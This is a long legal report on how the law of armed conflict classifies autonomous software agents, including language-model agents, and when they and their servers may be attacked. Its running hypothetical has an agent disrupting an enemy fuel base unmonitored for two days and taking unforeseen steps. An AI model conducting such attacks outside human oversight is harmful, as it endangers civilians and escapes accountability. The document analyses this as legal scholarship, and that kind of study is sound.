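# Autonomous software agents and the law of armed conflict: combatants, civilians and direct participation in hostilities

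## What do combatant and civilian status decide, and what is an autonomous software agent?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds the parties to a war while they fight it, and its rules are the same for both sides, whichever started the war. Most of the rules are in treaties, mainly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which governs international armed conflicts (mostly wars between states). The rest are customary law, which arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law obliges them to. Customary law matters on this subject because the United States and some other military powers never ratified Additional Protocol I.

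The law of armed conflict classifies people as combatants or civilians, and things as military objectives or civilian objects. A software agent here means a program that pursues a set task through computer networks without real-time human control. Nobody who drafted the treaties had such a program in mind, so lawyers now have to work out how to classify it and whose legal status counts when it acts.

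The division between combatants and civilians rests on the principle of distinction. Under Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish the civilian population from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) traces the principle to the axiom that the only acceptable action in war is to weaken the enemy's military potential. To apply this axiom, states need to define military potential, and they have written one definition for persons and another for objects.

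### Persons

In an international armed conflict, combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, except medical personnel and chaplains. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I gives them "the right to participate directly in hostilities". It defines armed forces broadly, as all organised forces, groups and units that are under a command responsible to the party and have an internal disciplinary system. Article 50 defines civilians by exclusion, as anyone who does not belong to certain listed categories, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian.

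Article 50 takes most of those categories from Article 4A of the Third Geneva Convention (*Geneva Convention Relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, 1949), which lists the people who become prisoners of war on capture. The list includes members of the armed forces and of militias that form part of them. Members of other militias and resistance movements qualify if their group belongs to a party to the conflict and meets four conditions: a commander responsible for subordinates, a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, arms carried openly, and operations that respect the laws of war. The list also includes regular forces loyal to a government that the enemy does not recognise, and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader, a group that lawyers call a levée en masse.

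Article 4A also covers the crews of merchant ships and civil aircraft, and people who accompany the armed forces without belonging to them, such as supply contractors and war correspondents. Article 50 does not exclude them from the civilian category. A supply contractor authorised by the army is therefore a civilian, whom the enemy may not attack, but becomes a prisoner of war if captured.

Combatant or civilian status decides whether a person may be attacked and whether a captor may prosecute them for fighting. The enemy may attack a combatant at any time, even one who is asleep or eating, until the combatant surrenders, is captured or is too seriously wounded to fight. Combatants also have immunity, which means a captor may not prosecute them for lawful acts of war, such as killing an enemy soldier in battle, but may prosecute them for war crimes. Article 51 protects civilians from attack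 "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". This phrase refers to specific hostile acts, but the exact test is contested. Civilians who take a direct part have no immunity, and a captor may prosecute them under ordinary criminal law.

| | Combatant | Civilian who stays out of the fighting | Civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May the enemy attack this person? | Yes, until surrender, capture or incapacity | No | Yes, for as long as the participation lasts |
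| Does this person have a right to fight? | Yes | No | No |
| Does this person become a prisoner of war? | Yes, as a rule | No, apart from authorised contractors, merchant crews and the like | Usually not |
| May the captor prosecute this person for fighting? | No, only for war crimes | The case does not arise | Yes, under domestic law, and for war crimes as well |

Suppose a uniformed army lieutenant and a civilian programmer on a short contract together disable an enemy air-defence radar through its computer network, and the programmer's work amounts to direct participation in hostilities. The enemy may lawfully attack both of them while they are doing this. A month later, it may still attack the lieutenant, but the programmer has returned to an ordinary job and regained civilian protection. If the enemy captures them, it can prosecute the programmer under any law it has on sabotage or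 computer crime, but it cannot try the lieutenant for disabling the radar.

Combatants lose the right to be prisoners of war if they fail to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack, or if the enemy catches them spying. Some states have claimed that people who fight without the right to do so belong to a separate category, "unlawful combatants", with neither a combatant's protections nor a civilian's. The wording of Article 50 leaves little room for such a category, because it defines everyone outside the listed groups as a civilian.

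Much of this does not apply in a non-international armed conflict, which is fought between a government and an organised armed group or between such groups. Article 3, common to all four Geneva Conventions, protects "persons taking no active part in the hostilities" but gives nobody a right to fight. The ICRC casebook explains that states do not want to give anyone the right to fight government forces. A captured rebel is therefore not a prisoner of war and may stand trial for treason or murder, even if he attacked only soldiers. Government soldiers depend on domestic law for their authority to use force.

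The duty to distinguish still applies in non-international conflicts. Henckaerts's 2005 *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* labels each rule by the kind of conflict it covers. It lists the duty to distinguish and the ban on attacking civilians as applying in both international and non-international conflicts. It lists the rules that define combatants and armed forces, and the rule on how combatants forfeit prisoner-of-war status, as applying only in international ones. So when the customary duty to distinguish refers to a "combatant" in a civil war, the word can mean only a fighter whom the other side may attack, and it confers no privilege. The ICRC proposes that members of an armed group who have a lasting fighting role, which it calls a continuous combat function, should not count as civilians. It concedes in its casebook that telling these members apart from the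 population is very difficult in practice.

### Things

The rules for classifying objects are much simpler than those for people. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. Every other object is civilian. An object's category can change with its use. A school becomes a military objective when an army puts its headquarters there, and can become a civilian object again when the army leaves.

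An object's category determines little beyond whether the enemy may attack it. An object has no right to fight, no immunity and no prisoner-of-war status. Military equipment that one side captures from the other becomes war booty, under a customary rule that Henckaerts lists for international conflicts. Weapons are objects, and lawyers call them and their associated equipment "means of warfare". Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to check whether the law would prohibit a new means of warfare before adopting it.

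An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule in Article 51 forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 also requires precautions, such as verifying the target and cancelling an attack if it turns out to be aimed at the wrong target. It places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

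### Software agents

Many hostile programs fall outside the definition of a software agent. A program that a person directs command by command does not qualify, however sophisticated it is, because a human controls it in real time. Software agents also differ from autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The two categories overlap when an agent is used as a weapon, but an agent may instead defend a network or collect information.

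Agents differ greatly in how much their makers decide in advance. Fixed-rule malware (malicious software) follows instructions that programmers wrote out in full, such as to do one thing if a condition is met and another if it is not. The programmers have to foresee the situations the program will meet. If they miss one, the program may stop or do something nobody planned.

Stuxnet, an early case, was a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and interfered with the centrifuges there. It spread through the plant's network without an operator, but people had chosen its target and limits before its release. It activated only on machines that held one particular Siemens product, and it had built-in safeguards against wider damage, including a self-destruct mechanism. The sabotage did not happen during an armed conflict, and lawyers disagree on whether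 it would have been enough to start one. If the law of armed conflict had applied, such a narrow design would probably have satisfied the rules on distinction and proportionality, at least based on what is publicly known.

The makers of adaptive malware set its aim and general range of actions but leave more of its behaviour open. It relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of written rules, and it can adjust to changes in the network around it. DeepLocker, a demonstration program from IBM Research, is a small step in this direction. It stayed inactive until a trained model recognised a pre-selected target by signs such as a face, a voice or a location. Mayhem, a system that is not malware, went further. It won a 2016 contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency by finding and repairing flaws in software and exploiting flaws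 in its opponents' software, without human help. Human experts were still considerably better at this work at the time.

An agent built on a language model needs the least preparation. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it run commands, read the results and write new code. The operator states a goal in ordinary language. The model generates a plan, carries out a step and revises the plan based on the result, repeating this cycle until it reaches the goal or a limit the operator set. Nobody writes down the steps in advance, and they can differ considerably between two runs from the same instruction. Such an agent could also write and release a fixed-rule program, so the categories can mix.

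By late 2026, language-model agents can often complete programming jobs unattended that would take a skilled engineer a working day or longer, and operators can set many of them to work together. The law professor Rain Liivoja writes in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) that AI has already made cyber operations faster and more autonomous. Liivoja suspects that AI will change cyber conflict more than other kinds of fighting, because an agent that works on computer networks does not need the sensors and moving parts that make it hard to put AI into physical weapons.

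It is harder to establish whether autonomous software agents have been used in war. Russia and Ukraine both use AI in their war to gather information and to run weapons with varying degrees of autonomy, and Israel has reportedly used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. Those are physical weapons, or aids to people who pick targets. Legal scholars writing in 2026 knew of no public report of a software agent carrying out an operation through networks in an armed conflict with nobody in control in real time. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because governments keep most of their cyber operations secret.

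### The Tallinn Manual

Almost no treaty deals with cyber operations directly, so lawyers have to apply general rules to them. Their usual guide is the Tallinn Manual. In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Estonia, invited independent experts to work out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. The American law professor Michael Schmitt directed the project. *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) contains the resulting 95 rules, each with a commentary. The second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2017), added the law of peacetime and has 154 rules.

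The second edition replaced the first and renumbered the rules, so the rule numbers in older literature no longer match. The rule on members of the armed forces went from 26 to 87, the one on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities from 35 to 97, the one on military objectives from 38 to 100, and the definition of means and methods of warfare from 41 to 103. The content of the wartime rules changed far less. The first group of experts wrote those rules and approved the changes to them.

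Neither edition binds any state. The introduction to Schmitt's second edition describes the manual as the opinion of the experts, acting in their personal capacity, on what the law was in June 2016. It is not an official document and does not represent the views of NATO, the centre or the governments that employed some of the participants. Delegations from more than fifty states and international organisations commented unofficially on drafts of the second edition. If a rule correctly restates custom, states must obey it because it is custom, not because it appears in the manual. There are still few official views that might confirm or contradict the experts. By October 2026, only 37 states had published a position on international law in cyberspace, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*.

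The experts had to agree unanimously on the text of each rule, and they put their disagreements into the commentary. One disagreement that affects many cyber cases is over what counts as an "attack". Much of the law on targeting restricts attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary, but it is not obvious when interference with a computer is violent. All the experts accepted that an operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. As Liivoja recounts for the Lieber Institute, most of them also counted a loss of function that requires replacing physical parts. A minority thought that disabling a system was enough by itself. Several states have since taken the view that the loss of data can be enough.

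The manual barely covers software agents. The glossary in Schmitt's first edition describes a software agent as a computer process that performs one or more tasks for a human user, and notes that such agents can operate autonomously and coordinate with one another. Its example is a program that searches databases on the web. This description is broader than the sense used in this report, since it also covers programs under constant human supervision. The second edition also notes that agents and worms can operate on their own. The experts did not consider in either edition what legal position an autonomous agent has, or how its autonomy affects the position of the people behind it.

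A third edition may take this up. The University of Reading announced that the CCDCOE had agreed to host it, with Schmitt again as director, and in 2021 the CCDCOE called for outside experts to contribute. An undated Just Security profile of Marko Milanovic, the project's co-general editor, lists the work as ongoing. The 2017 text is still the current one.

### The fuel base

Suppose two states are at war, and someone on one side instructs an agent built on a language model to disrupt the fuel supply at an enemy army logistics base. The person specifies the base and the desired result, but not the method. The agent then runs for two days, choosing and changing its methods without anyone approving or monitoring its steps.

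The person who gave the instruction might be an army officer, an employee of a military contractor, or a volunteer at home with no tie to the armed forces. Other people may have built the agent, and still others may own the computers it runs on. By the end of the second day, the agent may have taken steps toward its goal that none of these people had thought of.

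## Can a software agent itself be a combatant or a civilian?

The treaty rules on status apply to people. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I refers to "members of the armed forces", Article 50 to "any person", and Article 4A of the Third Geneva Convention to "persons". The treaties do not define "person" or "member", and their drafters had no reason to in 1949 and 1977. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, reads the Geneva Conventions as presuming that only human beings can belong to an armed force, a militia or a volunteer corps. Animals have no status under the Conventions either, although armies have long used them. Crootof finds only one reference to animals in the treaties on armed conflict, a ban on attaching booby-traps to them or their carcasses.

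A software agent would not become a civilian even if a national parliament gave it legal personality. Lawyers use the word "person" for more than human beings, and a company is a legal person in most countries. Lewis and Sweeney (2025), in *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, mention rivers and animals with some legal standing, including a puma that an Argentine court treated as a subject of rights. They found no legal proceeding in which an AI system had received legal personality. Companies already had legal personality when states drafted the Conventions, yet nobody classes a company as a civilian. Its employees are civilians and its buildings are civilian objects. The Conventions require a captor to feed prisoners, treat their wounds and let them write to their families, so the persons they refer to are clearly human beings.

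### What combatant status presupposes

The wording alone excludes a software agent. Combatant status may also make no sense for a program, because most of its conditions and consequences depend on a soldier having a life and liberty to lose. If so, the exclusion is more than an accident of old drafting that states could easily correct.

For an army to enrol the agent that is attacking the fuel base, the agent would have to be under a responsible command. It follows instructions and an officer can stop it, but a commander in the legal sense does more than give orders. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors who have effective control over subordinates, and who know or have reason to know of their crimes, must take reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. Crootof points out that the duty to punish exists because commanders cannot always prevent crimes by people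 who act independently. An officer can delete or retrain an agent that has gone wrong, but this corrects a fault rather than punishing anyone.

Article 43 also requires an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict. Armies do this through training and the threat of punishment. Crootof doubted that training could work for a machine, because courses for soldiers rely on them having common sense, an ability to apply general rules to new situations, and the basic morality that people acquire by growing up in a society. This objection was stronger in 2018 than it is now, since a language model can explain the proportionality rule and apply it to new facts, sometimes well. That does not show how reliably it would do so on the second day of an unattended operation, and there is still no equivalent of the threat of punishment for machines.

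Combatants must also distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. A programmer could easily add a label to the agent's code naming the army that uses it, but a defender who could read the label would block the program. The label would also do little to serve the purpose of a uniform, which is to help the enemy avoid shooting civilians by mistake. If the agent were a combatant, hiding in ordinary network traffic would be a failure to distinguish itself, but if it is a weapon, concealment is normal, although the law forbids some kinds of deception.

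Capture is harder to make sense of. A captured soldier is out of the fight, but defenders who isolate an agent on one of their servers may have only one copy, while others continue to run elsewhere. If the agent were a prisoner of war, Article 13 of the Third Convention would forbid mutilation and medical or scientific experiments on it, and Article 118 would require the captor to repatriate it without delay after active hostilities end. Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *"Embodied AI" and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, suggest that under these rules, taking a captured robot apart to learn how it works could become unlawful. They leave open whether reprogramming it to change sides would be a war crime. They see a benefit in such restrictions, because they might slow the spread of the technology. For software the result would be absurd, because the rules would treat it as an experiment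 on a prisoner of war when security staff take a hostile program apart, as they routinely do, to find out what it has done and how to remove it.

An agent could also appear to surrender by sending a message offering to stop, and then stopping. The rule against attacking people who surrender spares the lives of enemies who are no longer dangerous, but a program's owner can restore it from a backup. The defender also could not check that every copy had stopped.

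Combatant immunity matters only to someone whom a court could otherwise convict. Lewis (2022), in *On 'Responsible AI' in War*, notes that the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction only over human beings ("natural persons"). War crimes also require a guilty state of mind, usually intent or recklessness, and in Crootof's view no AI system in 2018 could be said to have acted with either. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in a 2013 book that courts could convict and punish robots much as they do people and companies, but no international court has the power to do so. Whether a human is legally responsible for the harm instead is a separate question.

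Unlike combatant status, civilian status does not depend on any ability to obey the law or stand trial, so a newborn baby is a civilian. An agent's lack of legal responsibility is therefore no reason to deny it the status. The better reasons are that Article 50 refers to persons and that the status exists to protect people from death and injury. An agent that a hospital uses to schedule operations is a civilian object and already has the protection the law gives such objects.

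### The agent as a means of warfare

Most lawyers conclude that an agent is a thing, and that it is a means of warfare when a party uses it to attack the enemy. The Tallinn Manual's commentary counts software among the means of cyber warfare if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for a cyber attack. An agent that only collects information may fall outside this definition, but it is still an object.

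Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defended the same view of physical weapons against campaigners who wanted a ban. Its epigraph is the old saying that a sword is never a killer but a tool in the killer's hands. On this view, the legal question is whether people can use the weapon lawfully, and Schmitt argued that they could.

The US Department of Defense takes this position in its *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015 and updated in 2023. As Lewis and Sweeney quote it, "it is persons who must comply with the law of war". The manual is one government's reading of the law and does not bind other states. Under the manual, as Crootof describes it, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon may have to take precautions such as monitoring it or building in a mechanism that shuts it down after a certain time. If an officer launched the agent against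 the fuel base, the question under the manual would be whether the officer took feasible precautions, such as setting a time limit or listing networks the agent must not enter, and not whether the agent complied.

Other governments have taken similar positions, and the states in the CCW talks agreed in 2019 on a principle against treating such weapons as human. Lewis and Sweeney also quote the ICRC's view that combatants cannot transfer their legal judgements to "a machine, a piece of software or an algorithm".

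Lewis gives this conclusion a theoretical basis. A state is a legal entity that can act only through others. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules on state responsibility, cites a 1923 opinion of the world court of the time: "States can act only by and through their agents and representatives." The commission adds that a state's conduct must consist of acts or omissions by one or more people. Lewis argues that existing law therefore presupposes human legal agents, and that a state may not delegate the exercise and implementation of its legal obligations, even in part, to an artificial agent.

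People who use an AI tool in war therefore need to understand well enough how it will perform in the circumstances, find out which law applies, and judge beforehand whether the planned use would be lawful. They also have to impose whatever limits the law requires, before and during use, and assess afterwards whether the use complied. Lewis calls these preconditions for respecting international law, and argues that a state may fail to respect the law if one of them is missing.

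Lewis and Sweeney develop the argument and answer two objections to it. The first is that there is too little evidence that the law reserves this role to humans. The second is that even if it once did, the assumption may be out of date, since machines might now do some of the mental work better than people. They reply that the second objection confuses carrying out a task with fulfilling the legal duty that involves it. A machine may perhaps carry out a task such as estimating how many civilians are near a target, but humans acting for the state must still be aware of the duty, intend to fulfil it, and make sure that each task meets the required standard. An officer may therefore be able to rely on an agent to sort the fuel base's computers into military and civilian ones. But if the sorting goes wrong, it is no answer to say that the agent judged the attack lawful.

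Their reply to the first objection is weaker. They say that states could not physically act without human beings when the present law began to form, but that fact about the past does not amount to a prohibition. State practice gives them better evidence. They searched mainly in English, with research assistants also searching in French, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, and found no state that expressly holds that an artificial agent can carry out a state's duties under the law of armed conflict. They acknowledge that silence does not prove acceptance, and they hedge their claim with "arguably". Still, anyone arguing that the law has changed would need to point to states that changed it.

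### Crootof's four analogies

Crootof accepts that autonomous weapon systems are weapons, but argues that calling them weapons resolves fewer legal questions than it seems to, because they can act independently and in ways nobody predicted. Crootof compares them with weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals to see whether the law on any of these would be adequate for autonomous weapon systems.

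The choice between weapon and combatant matters most, because the law regulates the two differently. A weapon's lawfulness depends on its design and capabilities, whereas a combatant's conduct can be lawful or unlawful, and the law tries to influence it through training and punishment. For an autonomous weapon to be lawful, it is enough that someone can use it in a way that distinguishes between military and civilian targets, for example by releasing it where there are no civilians. But combatants must tell lawful targets from unlawful ones themselves, and Crootof assumed that the machines of 2018 could not. If those machines were combatants, deploying them would be unlawful even where there were no civilians.

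*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies to critics of autonomous weapons in general, but the reply also amounts to an answer to Crootof. It argues that critics who object that the weapons cannot reliably distinguish between targets have misunderstood the principle, which is a requirement on combatants. If so, a machine's inability to distinguish is not itself a breach, and the combatant side of Crootof's contrast no longer holds. This seems right as a reading of current law. This reading does not make every deployment lawful, because the people who launch an attack must still comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and may be unable to if they cannot predict what the weapon will do. The contrast would also disappear if an agent could tell targets apart as well as a trained soldier, because both analogies would then give the same answer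 on this point.

Crootof's contrast is more useful for understanding the political debate, where both sides switch between the analogies. Supporters of a ban compare the machines with soldiers when they argue that robots cannot show mercy or obey the law, and with weapons when they argue that states could ban them as they banned blinding lasers. Opponents say that people can use autonomous weapons lawfully, like other weapons, but also that these weapons would be more humane than soldiers because they do not get tired or want revenge. Crootof admits to having done the same in earlier work. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the criticisms that depend on comparison with people, including the claim that machines could never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion.

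Crootof thinks none of the four analogies fits. The weapon analogy plays down independent action. Legal review under Article 36 assumes that soldiers will use the same weapon that lawyers approved, but a system that learns during use may become significantly different. Crootof suggests short deployments, regular reviews and resets, or a ban on learning in the functions that select and attack targets. An agent built on a language model raises a similar problem even if the model does not change, because the agent writes new code during use. A reviewer could not have examined the tools that the fuel-base agent wrote on the second day.

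*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a more recent defence of continuity, does not deal with Crootof's objection, which is mainly about unpredictability. It places AI in a long line of technologies, from long-range artillery to strategic bombing, that have put more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and argues that AI does not fundamentally change the moral structure. This may be correct about distance, but distance does not in itself make a weapon unpredictable, since a gunner miles from the target still knows roughly what the shell will do.

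The combatant analogy overstates how independent an autonomous system is. An enemy may deceive or coerce a soldier, but the soldier keeps some ability to choose. An operator can switch an autonomous system to direct control or rewrite its program, and a hacker may take it over completely.

Like autonomous weapons, child soldiers act independently but may be unable to form the guilty mind that a war crime requires. However, the law bans their use in order to protect children from the horrors of war, and a machine needs no such protection. Recruiting and using child soldiers is a crime, so there is always an adult to prosecute. If the same rule applied to software agents, anyone who used one in hostilities would commit a war crime, however carefully they had limited it. No such ban exists, and Crootof thinks states are unlikely to adopt one.

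Animals are the closest match to software agents. They act on their own and sometimes unpredictably, nobody can teach them the law, and their handlers manage the risk by training them and restricting their use. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers used Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol, so on the battlefield the dogs went for the Soviet tanks, whose smell they knew. Software can fail in a similar way when it learns to respond to something that accompanied the target in training but does not identify it. However, there is almost no law on animals in war to borrow. Medieval courts tried animals and sentenced pigs to death for killing infants, but today it is unclear who would be held responsible if a military dog carried a bomb under a school bus. Adopting the analogy would therefore add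 no rules, although the general law on attacks would still bind the handler.

Crootof also objects that all four analogies imply a single thing with a body. Autonomous weapons may be networks of sensors and vehicles, or malware, which has no body and can copy itself and spread. Crootof suggests that "autonomous agent" might be a better term than "autonomous weapon system". Crootof recommends that states supplement the existing rules with new law on legal review, training and accountability, but this recommendation does not give agents an intermediate status now.

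### Ohlin's rational opponent

Jens Ohlin, another American law professor, approached the question from the enemy's point of view in a 2016 article, *The Combatant's Stance*. He expected that people would eventually need a way to evaluate whether artificial agents are rational, and adapted a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's test, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Ohlin thought it absurd to require a weapon to look human, and considered its behaviour instead. As Grimal and Pollard quote it, his test is whether the machine's non-linguistic behaviour, seen from a distance, would be "functionally indistinguishable from any other combatant engaged in an armed conflict".

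Although Ohlin was writing about weapon systems, the test suits software better than robots. A soldier can usually recognise a robot, but the people defending the fuel base's network see only traces in their logs, such as failed passwords, copied files and changed settings. If an intruder tries one route, gives up and looks for another, they may be unable to tell whether it is a person or a program. They will have to work out its goal and its probable next move, as they would with a human opponent. For this purpose it is sensible to treat the agent as rational, whatever its legal status.

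The test would not work as a rule on legal status because it cannot distinguish an independent machine from one that a person controls. A drone with a human pilot would pass, since from a distance it behaves exactly as a human combatant has decided it should, but the drone is a weapon and the pilot is the combatant. Status would also vary with the observer. The same program might count as a combatant to a defender with poor logs and as a tool to one with better logs.

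Ohlin still holds humans responsible. Crootof reports that his article proposes graduated criminal liability for commanders who deploy autonomous weapons that go on to commit war crimes. A machine could therefore be a rational opponent in Ohlin's sense without having a soldier's rights and duties.

### Grimal and Pollard's civilian robots

Grimal and Pollard ask whether the concept of a civilian should extend beyond human beings. They consider whether a soldier could recognise that a civilian robot is taking part in hostilities, whereas most writers on autonomous weapons discuss whether a machine could recognise that a person is doing so. They accept that property cannot take part in hostilities under current law, but argue that this rule will cause problems when robots become more capable.

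Grimal and Pollard propose a preliminary test: whether a robot's behaviour is equivalent to human behaviour, or indistinguishable from it, apart from the fact that people can see the robot is not human. If not, the robot remains an object. If so, soldiers should assess it as they would a civilian whom they suspect of direct participation in hostilities, applying the usual three requirements, which concern the harm, its causal link to the act, and the act's connection to the conflict. The ICRC reads these requirements narrowly in its Interpretive Guidance, but Grimal and Pollard prefer the wider reading of two critics of the Guidance, Schmitt and William Boothby.

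They apply the test to four imagined cases, each with more advanced technology than the one before.

| Technology | What happens | Does it pass the "but for" test? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious code | A civilian releases code that waits for a weakness in the enemy's firewall and then paralyses military and civilian systems | No | The civilian takes a direct part; the code is a tool |
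| Driverless truck | A party to the conflict hires it to carry sensitive military material to a store near the battlefield | Probably not | The truck does not participate, but may become a military objective |
| Care robot | It carries a patient out of a damaged house and injures approaching soldiers because it assesses them as a threat to the patient | Yes | It takes a direct part on the wider reading; the narrower one leaves this uncertain |
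| Personal assistant | Without its owners' knowledge, it helps an armed group that they support, by manipulating vehicles, navigation systems, arms shipments and payments | Yes, easily | It takes a direct part, if the law allows property to do so |

The care robot example shows why Grimal and Pollard want to change the law. The soldiers had lawfully attacked a military base next door, and nobody had attacked the patient directly. An object must contribute to military action before it becomes a military objective, and it is hard to say that the robot does, because it acts for the patient and supports neither side. In case of doubt, the law presumes that such an object is civilian. Grimal and Pollard fear that the robot would be better protected than a person, because soldiers would have to hold back from a machine that was injuring them but, on the wider reading, could shoot a human who did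 the same.

This is a real difficulty, but the proposed solution goes much further than the problem requires. Lawyers could instead interpret "effective contribution to military action" to include the use of an object to injure a party's troops. This would let the soldiers respond without treating the robot as a person. The test also measures how closely the machine resembles a human being, when soldiers under fire need to know whether it is dangerous. A crude automatic gun would fail the test but could kill them just as easily.

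### Should the proposal extend to software?

Grimal and Pollard limit their proposal to robots. In a note early in the article, they exclude cyber systems and other AI that has no physical form, but they give no reason. If the limit is sound, a software agent cannot benefit from the proposal, however capable it becomes.

One possible justification is that the article is largely about soldiers in cities who meet a machine face to face and have seconds to decide. A robot may look so human that soldiers would have to treat it as a human being, regardless of the law. But nobody meets a software agent face to face, and someone who finds one in a network usually has more time to decide.

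The cases do not support the limit, though. The personal assistant has a body but does not use it in its hostile acts. It redirects vehicles and payments through networks, at a distance from the damage, as a software agent would. It is hard to see why the same program should fail a test of behaviour if it did the same things from a rented server.

The malicious code is also an unfair test case for software in general, because it waits for one condition and then carries out one plan, much like the fixed-rule malware that already existed. Grimal and Pollard say that the case shows the difference between AI with a body and AI without one, but they also say that a machine must be capable of "sincere, independent participation". If the code fails because it is simple, a language-model agent that chooses its own methods for two days might pass. If it fails because it has no body, it fails for something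 other than its behaviour, even though the test is meant to examine behaviour. The wording of the test does not resolve this, because it sets aside a machine's appearance and a program has none.

Extending the proposal to software would remove the arbitrary limit, but the consequences would be worse than for robots. The Interpretive Guidance suspends a civilian's protection only while each hostile act lasts. If agents were civilians, a defender could not deliberately delete one that was idle between two intrusions, because that would be an attack on a civilian. Grimal and Pollard see a version of this problem in the personal assistant, and propose that a civilian who has participated more than twice should remain a lawful target until its conduct shows that it no longer intends to take part. It is unclear how a program could show this, or whether an old copy's participation would count against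 a new one.

The ability to copy software agents creates further problems. If each agent counted as a civilian under the proportionality rule, a party could load ten thousand copies onto the computers in a military data centre and make any attack on it look disproportionate. Grimal and Pollard also ask whether a group of robots could form a levée en masse, and how many it would take. Robots can be counted by their bodies, but software would first need a rule on whether a thousand copies are one participant or a thousand, and another on where a program must run to be an inhabitant of the invaded territory.

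## When may an agent, and the computers it runs on, be attacked?

If a software agent is an object, the enemy may attack it only if it is a military objective. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a military objective must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

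A tank contributes to military action by its nature, and a mountain pass on an army's route does so by its location. "Use" refers to what an object does now, and "purpose" to what it will do later. The same computer can run a payroll one day and help plan an air raid the next. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of strikes in the Gulf in March 2026, treats use and purpose as decisive for data centres.

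Lawyers disagree on how close the contribution must be. The US *Law of War Manual* does not require it to be direct or proximate, but a study group of the International Law Association wanted a proximate link between the object and the fighting. The Just Security analysis treats this threshold as fairly low and relies more on the military advantage requirement. Under the US manual, an advantage is definite if it is concrete and perceptible rather than speculative, but it need not be immediate.

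### The agent, its server and the hacker's laptop

The agent attacking the fuel base easily meets both conditions while it is running. Its operator uses it to cut off an army's fuel, and stopping it keeps the fuel flowing. A copy that an officer has stored for release next week contributes by its purpose. The defenders will probably first find the agent on their own network. Removing an intruder's program from one's own computer is not violence against the adversary, so the rules on attacks hardly matter until the defenders act against a machine somewhere else.

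Suppose the officer has rented a server that runs only the agent. The server is a military objective because of how it is used, and the enemy may disable it through the network or bomb it, if the attack is otherwise lawful. If the agent moves to another machine and nobody plans to bring it back, the server becomes a civilian object again.

An agent looking for a better route might also take over the computer of a dentist who knows nothing about the war. Article 52 does not depend on the owner's consent or knowledge, so the dentist's computer could become a military objective while the agent works through it. The condition of military advantage gives the dentist some protection, because destroying the computer gains the defenders little if they can block traffic from its address.

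Tilman Rodenhäuser, a legal adviser at the ICRC, warns in *Civilian hackers in war* (2026) that civilian hackers' computers and digital infrastructure are at risk too, because they may become military objectives whatever the hacker's own status. But if a volunteer starts an autonomous agent from a laptop and the agent then runs for two days in a rented cloud, destroying the laptop on the second day will not stop it. The attacker would need some other military advantage, such as preventing the volunteer from launching another agent. Bombing the volunteer's home would also endanger family and neighbours, whom the attacker must take into account under the proportionality rule.

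### What copying does to military advantage

A program is easy to copy, so deleting one copy may achieve very little. Lawyers disagree about the same problem with stored data. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two law professors at the US Military Academy, gives the example of a server that stores military satellite images. The server may contribute effectively to military action, but if the same images exist elsewhere, destroying it might not bring the military advantage the law requires. The server would then remain a civilian object.

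The Just Security analysis takes the opposite view on status. It holds that striking one of several data centres with the same data still brings a definite advantage, and that the small size of this advantage matters when the attacker weighs it against civilian harm. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, goes further and says that the assessment of advantage must not depend on whether backups exist. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 52, since the existence of backups is one of the "circumstances ruling at the time".

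Whether deleting one copy of an agent offers a definite military advantage depends on what the other copies are doing. If twenty copies are each attacking a different fuel pump, deleting one saves a pump, which is a definite advantage. If nineteen of them are spares that start automatically when the first one stops, deleting the first may gain only a few seconds. Even then, the defenders could plan to delete all twenty. Several states declared when they ratified the Protocol that they judge military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. On that reading, each deletion can count as part of the larger operation.

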